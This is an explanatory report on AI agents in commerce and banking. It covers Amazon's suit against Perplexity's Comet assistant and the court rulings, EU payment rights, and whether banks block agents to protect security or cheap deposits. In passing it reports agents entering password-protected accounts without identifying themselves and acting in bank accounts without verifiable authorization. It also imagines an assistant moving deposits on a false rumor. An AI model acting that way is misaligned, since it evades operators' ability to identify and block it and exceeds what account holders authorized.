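Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant violated Amazon's terms by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use a "user-agent string", a short piece of text that a browser sends to a website. The string would have shown that the user had switched on an AI agent and, Amazon said, made it possible to block the assistant (SCC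 Online, 2026). Perplexity replied that the assistant couldn't operate wholly independently and relied on the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers.

Amazon won at first, when a federal court in California ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that an agent may break the law if it keeps entering users' accounts on a website that prohibits AI agents, even with the user's permission. Banks could have used almost the same argument against agents that log in with a customer's password.

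On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, threw out the order. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that Amazon was unlikely to win under either the CFAA or California's similar law. The court reasoned that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's interpretation. The case then went back to the lower court, as McCarthy (2026) explained in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

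#### What the ruling means for banks

The ruling makes it harder for a bank to treat a customer's agent as a hacker. It doesn't require Amazon to let agents in, and it doesn't stop JPMorgan from blocking them, so a customer can't use the decision to get a blocked agent back into JPMorgan. The bank could also try other claims against the agent's maker, such as inducing customers to break their contracts.

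The decision also has limits. The court ruled only on a temporary order, so Amazon can still try to prove its case. Federal courts in New York, where JPMorgan and Citi have their headquarters, don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided only "on the facts presented".

Where an agent runs could matter a great deal to banks. Comet is a browser that runs on the user's own computer, so it is fairly natural to say that the user is visiting the website with a tool. Other agents open websites from their maker's servers, perhaps while the customer is asleep. For those agents, a court could more easily find that the maker, rather than the customer, accessed the bank's computers.

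An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), would help the bank in that situation. A company used automated software to enter Facebook with its users' permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the company had broken the CFAA, and compared it to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then visits the bank carrying a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't oblige the bank to let that person in. A bank that had told Meta to keep Muse out would try to argue that it was in the same position as Facebook.

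The August ruling may also give agents less reason to identify themselves. Amazon complained that Perplexity's assistant didn't identify itself, and the court still thought Amazon was unlikely to win. If other courts agree, banks may have to rely on their own detection, their contracts, or offers of better access for agents that identify themselves. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), writing for companies that face the same problem, call the decision "an early and influential guidepost".

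### The right to pay through a third party in Europe

Customers in the European Union and the United Kingdom have a kind of payment right that US customers lack. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, a customer can have a licensed company send a payment instruction to her bank. The UK has a similar rule. The bank can't require a contract with the company first, and it generally can't charge more because the payment came through a third party. It can refuse access if it has evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent use, but it must then report the refusal to its regulator.

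A customer in Paris could therefore use a licensed app to pay a €200 electricity bill from her bank account even if her bank had not chosen the app as a partner, whereas JPMorgan can refuse the same instruction in New York.

The right covers only licensed providers, so Meta would need a license or a licensed partner before Muse could use this route. The customer also normally has to approve each payment with two forms of proof, such as her phone and her fingerprint, and the approval has to be tied to the amount and the payee. An agent could prepare the payment, but she would usually have to confirm it. Bank of America has asked for something similar.

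The UK has gone a little further by requiring its nine largest banks to support standing permissions for transfers between a customer's own accounts. The customer sets the limits once, and the licensed company can then move money within them without asking each time. An agent could use this mandatory arrangement to top up her checking account before the rent is due, but not to pay her electric company.

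These laws were written for apps and don't address AI agents, so they leave some of the same gaps as American law. In May, the law firm Freshfields (2026) found no UK guidance on who should pay when an agent makes a fraudulent payment. It suggested that regulators might copy the existing rules for customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster. Under those rules, the customer's bank usually refunds up to £85,000 and splits the cost equally with the bank that received the money. If regulators applied them to an agent that sent £2,000 to a fraudster, each bank would lose about £1,000, and the agent's maker would pay nothing unless a contract required it to. Freshfields therefore advised payment companies to consider sharing the risk with developers by contract.

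Europe's experience weakens the claim that a bank must choose every company that sends it payment instructions. But Europe relies on a public authority to license those companies, and the United States has no equivalent license for agent makers. The closest proposal, Senator Mark Warner's draft bill, would require large online platforms to admit agents that users had appointed to act in their best interests, according to his office's summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026). The summary mentions online commerce and social media, but it is unclear whether a bank would count as a platform.

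## Whether the blocks protect customers or cheap deposits

US banks can mostly refuse a customer's agent without breaking the law, so their reasons matter. They cite security, but an agent that looks for the best interest rate could also cost them a lot of money, because large banks pay little or no interest on many of their deposits.

### How a bank earns from deposits

A bank makes much of its money from net interest income, the difference between what it earns on loans and what it pays for deposits. Wells Fargo's net interest income was $12.52 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Shetti (2026) reported in *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income*. Its net income, after all costs, was $5.95 billion.

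Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1%, and her bank lends the money at 7% to someone buying a car. Over a year the bank collects $700 and pays her $10. It uses the other $690 to cover bad loans, staff, branches and the cost of running her account, and keeps the rest as profit. If the bank paid her 4%, it would have only $300 left for all of that. If she moved her money elsewhere, the bank would have to borrow $10,000 from someone else to keep lending, perhaps at close to 4%, and would again have about $300 left.

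Some deposits cost banks more than this. The consultancy Deloitte put the average cost of US banks' interest-bearing deposits at 2.5% in the first half of 2025. That average includes products such as certificates of deposit, which pay more because the customer agrees to leave the money for a fixed period. According to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*, the national rate in June 2025 was only 0.07% on interest-bearing checking accounts and 0.38% on savings accounts, while the best online savings accounts paid more than 4%.

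### Why the money stays

McKinsey argues that most people either don't notice what rate they get or lack the time and tools to improve it. They care more about having one convenient bank that waives fees and handles their bills. The newsletter article *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* suggests that switching costs, federal deposit insurance and not knowing where to look also play a part, though it labels this as speculation. Insurance may explain why people prefer a bank to an investment fund, but not why they accept 0.38% from one insured bank when another insured one pays 4%.

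The gain can also be too small to bother with. Someone with $2,000 to spare would earn an extra $78 a year by moving it from an account paying 0.1% interest to one paying 4%.

An agent would remove some of these obstacles and leave others in place:

| Why the money stays | What an agent could change |
|---|---|
| The customer hasn't noticed the rate | It could tell her, even with read-only access |
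| Opening an account and moving money is a chore | It could do most of the work, but only with write access |
| She needs the money for bills | It could move only the surplus and bring it back in time, if it forecasts her spending well |
| She likes having everything at one bank | Very little |
| She doesn't trust an unfamiliar bank | It could check that the bank is insured, but she would also have to trust the agent |

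### Torsten Slok's warning

Torsten Slok is chief economist at Apollo Global Management, a large investment company. On 27 September, less than three weeks after Meta launched Muse, he published *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* on Apollo's website. He warned that assistants like Muse could soon automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%, while checking accounts paid a national average of 0.1%. His examples included the financial technology company SoFi, which paid 4.5%, according to 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026). If every household used an agent this way, he argued, banks could lose much of the cheap deposits they use to make loans, and the whole financial system would have a problem.

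Alongside Slok's rates, news reports often cite the roughly $1.6 trillion that customers of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo keep in accounts that pay no interest. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) credits the figure to the Financial Times. Albu, who also drew on the newspaper, reported that these deposits equal 16% of the three banks' liabilities. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the banks' combined annual earnings.

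Three percent of $1.6 trillion is $48 billion, so the published figure of $47 billion presumably uses a more exact total. As a forecast, it is much too high because it assumes that every dollar would earn 3%, including money that companies keep on hand to pay wages and suppliers. Interest is also tax-deductible, so at the 21% federal corporate rate, a $47 billion cost would reduce after-tax profit by about $37 billion.

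If the owners of a quarter of the money demanded 3%, the cost would be about $12 billion. But a bank that raises the rate on an account normally pays it to every holder of that account, including those who would never have left. A minority of customers with agents could therefore cost a bank more than the extra interest on their own balances, unless the bank could offer the higher rate only to them.

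Higher rates on savings accounts would be a separate cost to banks. Americans hold roughly $3.8 trillion in these accounts. If competition from agents pushed the average rate from about 1.9% to 4%, US banks would pay about $79 billion more in interest a year, according to a Reuters calculation cited in The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits*.

The gain for a household is small but worthwhile. A household that moves $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% would earn $400 a year in interest instead of $10, a gain of $390 before tax. Across Slok's range of rates, the gain would be between $320 and $490. If the household needs $4,000 for bills, it could move only $6,000 and would gain $234. If a badly timed transfer caused a $35 overdraft fee, that would cancel nearly two months of the extra interest.

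### Charles Scharf's reply

Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, thinks this fear is overblown. On the bank's 13 October earnings call, he said that higher-rate products had long been available and that any depositor who wanted one could quickly arrange it online, 凤凰网 reported.

Scharf has a reason to reassure investors, because his bank holds part of the $1.6 trillion, but his argument is still good. If customers have been able to earn 4% with a few minutes' work and haven't done so, perhaps they don't care much about their interest rate, in which case they won't ask an agent to improve it.

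Slok could answer Scharf that online banking made it easier to move money, but the customer still has to notice the rate, compare the alternatives and remember to act. An agent with a standing instruction would do all of this every night, so the customer would only have to think about it when setting up the agent.

### What depositors have done so far

The history of online banking mostly supports Scharf, though it is only a partial test. In October 2000, Business Week asked on its cover whether traditional banks could survive the internet. According to Open Banker, none of the newcomers that threatened them lasted as an independent company. Today 77% of consumers manage their accounts mainly through digital channels that banks built. But customers can keep using their old bank's app while moving their savings elsewhere, so the survival of the old banks doesn't prove that they kept their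 cheap deposits.

According to *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*, balances in demand-deposit accounts that pay no interest grew by 28% a year over five years, more than tripling, while balances in accounts that pay interest grew by 3% a year. Easy digital transfers did not empty the accounts that pay no interest. But the period probably includes much of the pandemic, when households saved unusually large amounts and leaving cash idle cost them little because interest rates were near zero. The growth is therefore weaker evidence about what people do when another account pays 4%.

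The gap of more than 3.6 percentage points that McKinsey found in 2025 is better evidence on that point, because it lasted even though customers could have moved their money using their phones. Deloitte's 2.5% average suggests that some depositors do get a decent rate, so those who care about rates may have already moved much of their money. The money still in the 0.38% accounts would then belong disproportionately to people who are hard to persuade to move it.

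Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in a single day in 2023, a figure that the consultancy Datos Insights cites in *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure*. Most of that money belonged to businesses that feared losing it because their balances were far above the federal insurance limit. They had a much stronger reason to move their money than an insured customer who could earn another $390 a year.

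These episodes suggest that easier transfers help people who have already decided to move their money do so faster, but do little to persuade others to move theirs. They don't show what happens when software makes the decision, and none of them provides a comparison of similar customers with and without an agent. JPMorgan could make that comparison by offering its own cash-sweep tool to some customers before others and measuring how much cash leaves each group's checking accounts.

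Scharf is probably right in the short term. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made it unlikely that Muse or another agent would sweep up everyone's deposits any time soon. Muse does not yet transfer money between banks itself, and Schwab catches few clients trying to give agents access to their accounts. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, judged that Slok might be premature, but not by much. Slok's argument will become much stronger if agents get permission to move money and a popular one offers to find the best rate during setup.

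### What a loss of cheap deposits would do

If cheap deposits help to keep banks lending, a bank that protects them might also be protecting the public. The strength of this argument depends on how fast the money leaves.

A slow loss of deposits would mostly redistribute profit. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, argues that most of the cash would stay in the banking system, so agents would threaten banks' profits long before they threatened total deposits. When a customer moves $10,000 from Wells Fargo to SoFi, SoFi can lend it, but Wells Fargo might lend less or charge its borrowers more.

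The increase for borrowers may not be very large. If the $1.6 trillion is 16% of the three banks' liabilities, those liabilities total about $10 trillion, and an extra $47 billion would raise their average cost by 0.47 percentage points. If the banks recovered this evenly from all their loans and investments, someone with a $20,000 car loan would pay about $94 more in the first year. The borrower would pay more if the banks recovered the money only from loans, and less if shareholders accepted lower profits.

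Large banks also have some room before they must cut lending. For the first quarter of 2026, Wells Fargo reported average deposits of $1,415 billion and average loans of $996 billion, a difference of $419 billion. However, banks keep much of such money in bonds rather than cash, and a bank that has to sell bonds quickly after interest rates have risen may take a loss. News of a loss like that helped set off the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

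A fast loss is therefore much more dangerous. On 16 November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that agents might move deposits on their own as soon as they detected a better rate or a bank in trouble, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*. Banks and their regulators would then have less time to react. The campaign group Better Markets is also concerned that many people's agents rely on the same few models. Suppose 200,000 customers of a regional bank use one assistant and keep $20,000 each there. If the assistant acts on a false rumor and moves all their deposits, the bank could lose $4 billion overnight.

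US regulators already limit how much weaker banks can rely on deposits placed by brokers, who shop around for rates on behalf of many customers, because this money can leave quickly. An AI agent that chooses accounts for its users does much the same job, but it is unclear whether the rules would cover it.

In *Wall Street Just Admitted The Economy Relies On Theft* (2026), the journalist David Sirota calls Slok's warning an accidental confession that the financial system depends on fleecing depositors. "Theft" goes too far, since customers agree to the rate, can leave, and often get payment services and branches without a separate fee. But Sirota has a good point about who pays. If low rates keep banks stable, the customers who watch their money least closely bear much of the cost, while borrowers and shareholders share the benefit.

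Banks have fairer ways to stay stable than blocking agents. They could hold more capital, or offer a better rate to customers who agree to leave their money for six months. Neither would stop a sudden run by agents, but a short delay on large automated transfers might, and customers who only want a better rate would lose very little by waiting. The danger of a run is a good reason to slow agents down, but not to stop customers from ever using one to earn 4%.

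### Evidence on the banks' motives

The banks were certainly concerned about deposits. Albu reported that lenders told regulators agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products on customers' behalf. Jamie Dimon had earlier told the World Economic Forum that agents "may lead to us winning and losing big areas", as quoted in Abbott's *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*. Abbott works for the consultancy Accenture, which sells advice to banks, and he treats agents as a direct threat to their income.

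A bank can worry about deposits and still block agents for security reasons. Dimon's remark was about competition in general and doesn't explain a policy on password log-ins. The timing doesn't show the banks' motive either, because the October blocks came soon after both Slok's warning and the launch of Muse.

JPMorgan's Smart Cash is meant to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products, according to PYMNTS. This is close to what Slok feared an outside agent would do, except that the money stays with JPMorgan. The bank is evidently willing to give up some cheap deposits to keep the customer. It also can't easily claim that automatic transfers are inherently too dangerous, though it can fairly say it knows how its own software works and can limit where the money goes.

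Other banks are also more comfortable with agents when the banks run the controls. The Jerusalem Post describes an experiment by HSBC and Ant Digital, not yet open to customers, in which an agent found a digital service, used it and paid for it with bank deposits while HSBC's systems assessed the risk. Schwab's assistant, Charley, gives clients a reason to stay with Schwab's own products, but an in-house assistant is an ordinary way to compete and is weak evidence of why Schwab blocks other agents.

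Some of the banks' conduct doesn't fit well with a plan to protect deposits. The large US banks still let approved services read balances, which is all an agent needs to tell a customer that her $10,000 could earn $390 more elsewhere. A bank mainly worried about deposits would have wanted to prevent that advice too. But the customers who ignore such advice hold the cheapest deposits, and only an agent that can move money would move those.

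JPMorgan's block on agents that shop with customers' credit cards is a clearer case, because a wish to keep cheap deposits can't explain it. Credit card purchases don't draw on a checking account, and the bank normally earns a fee on each one, so the block probably costs it money. JPMorgan may want to control how its customers shop.

Schwab's case is mixed. Like many brokerages, it earns money on clients' uninvested cash, and its ban on transfers by AI models keeps that cash at Schwab. But Wurster also says clients trade through AI models. Money market funds, which hold short-term debt, usually pay much more than a brokerage's default cash account. If clients can trade these funds through AI models, a model could already move their idle cash into one.

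The security concern would exist even if every account paid 5% interest, because a thief with a stolen password would be just as dangerous. Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorization. He may have been relying on the banks' own reports, but the Fed is also responsible for the stability of the financial system and doesn't benefit from JPMorgan's profit margin.

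The evidence suggests that banks are protecting both customers and cheap deposits. Security adequately explains why they refuse to let agents log in with a customer's password. It doesn't fully explain why they block even small payments by an identified agent that has the customer's approval. Banks may be less eager to find a way to allow those payments if they lose money on deposits when agents work well.

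### Conduct that would separate the two motives

Keeping an agent from moving money protects a customer from theft and also protects her bank's deposits, so the October blocks can't tell the two motives apart. Later decisions could:

| Decision | What a concern for security would lead a bank to do | What a concern for deposits would lead a bank to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the customer's own account at another bank | Allow them early, once it has verified the account | Refuse them even after it allows bill payments |
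| Its own sweep tool | Hold it to the same tests as outside agents | Exempt it, or let agents move money only into the bank's own products |
| Account data for outside agents | Include the interest rate | Leave the rate out or make it hard to obtain |
| Delays on transfers | Base them on the amount and the risk of fraud | Make them longer when money goes to a competitor |
| Conditions for approval | Publish a test and a date | Add new conditions after agents meet the old ones |

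Transfers between a customer's own accounts are the most useful test of whether a block protects customers or deposits, because the two goals favor different treatment. Sending $5,000 to a savings account the customer has owned for years at another bank is safer than sending $200 to a company she has never paid, but a bank worried about losing deposits would object more to the $5,000 transfer. The bank would have to confirm that the savings account belongs to her, since a thief could open one in her name, but banks already know how to do that.

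The bank could also compete for the money. A senior partner at the consultancy Simon-Kucher, quoted by Albu, said banks would need to give customers reasons to keep their savings with them, such as loyalty programs linked to borrowing rates. A customer with a mortgage might accept 2% on her savings in return for a cheaper loan, and a good agent could work out whether the offer was worth taking. The columnist Andy Mukherjee argues in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (2026) that lenders can no longer profit easily from customers' inertia. A bank that agreed with him would improve its rates whether or not it gave agents access to accounts.
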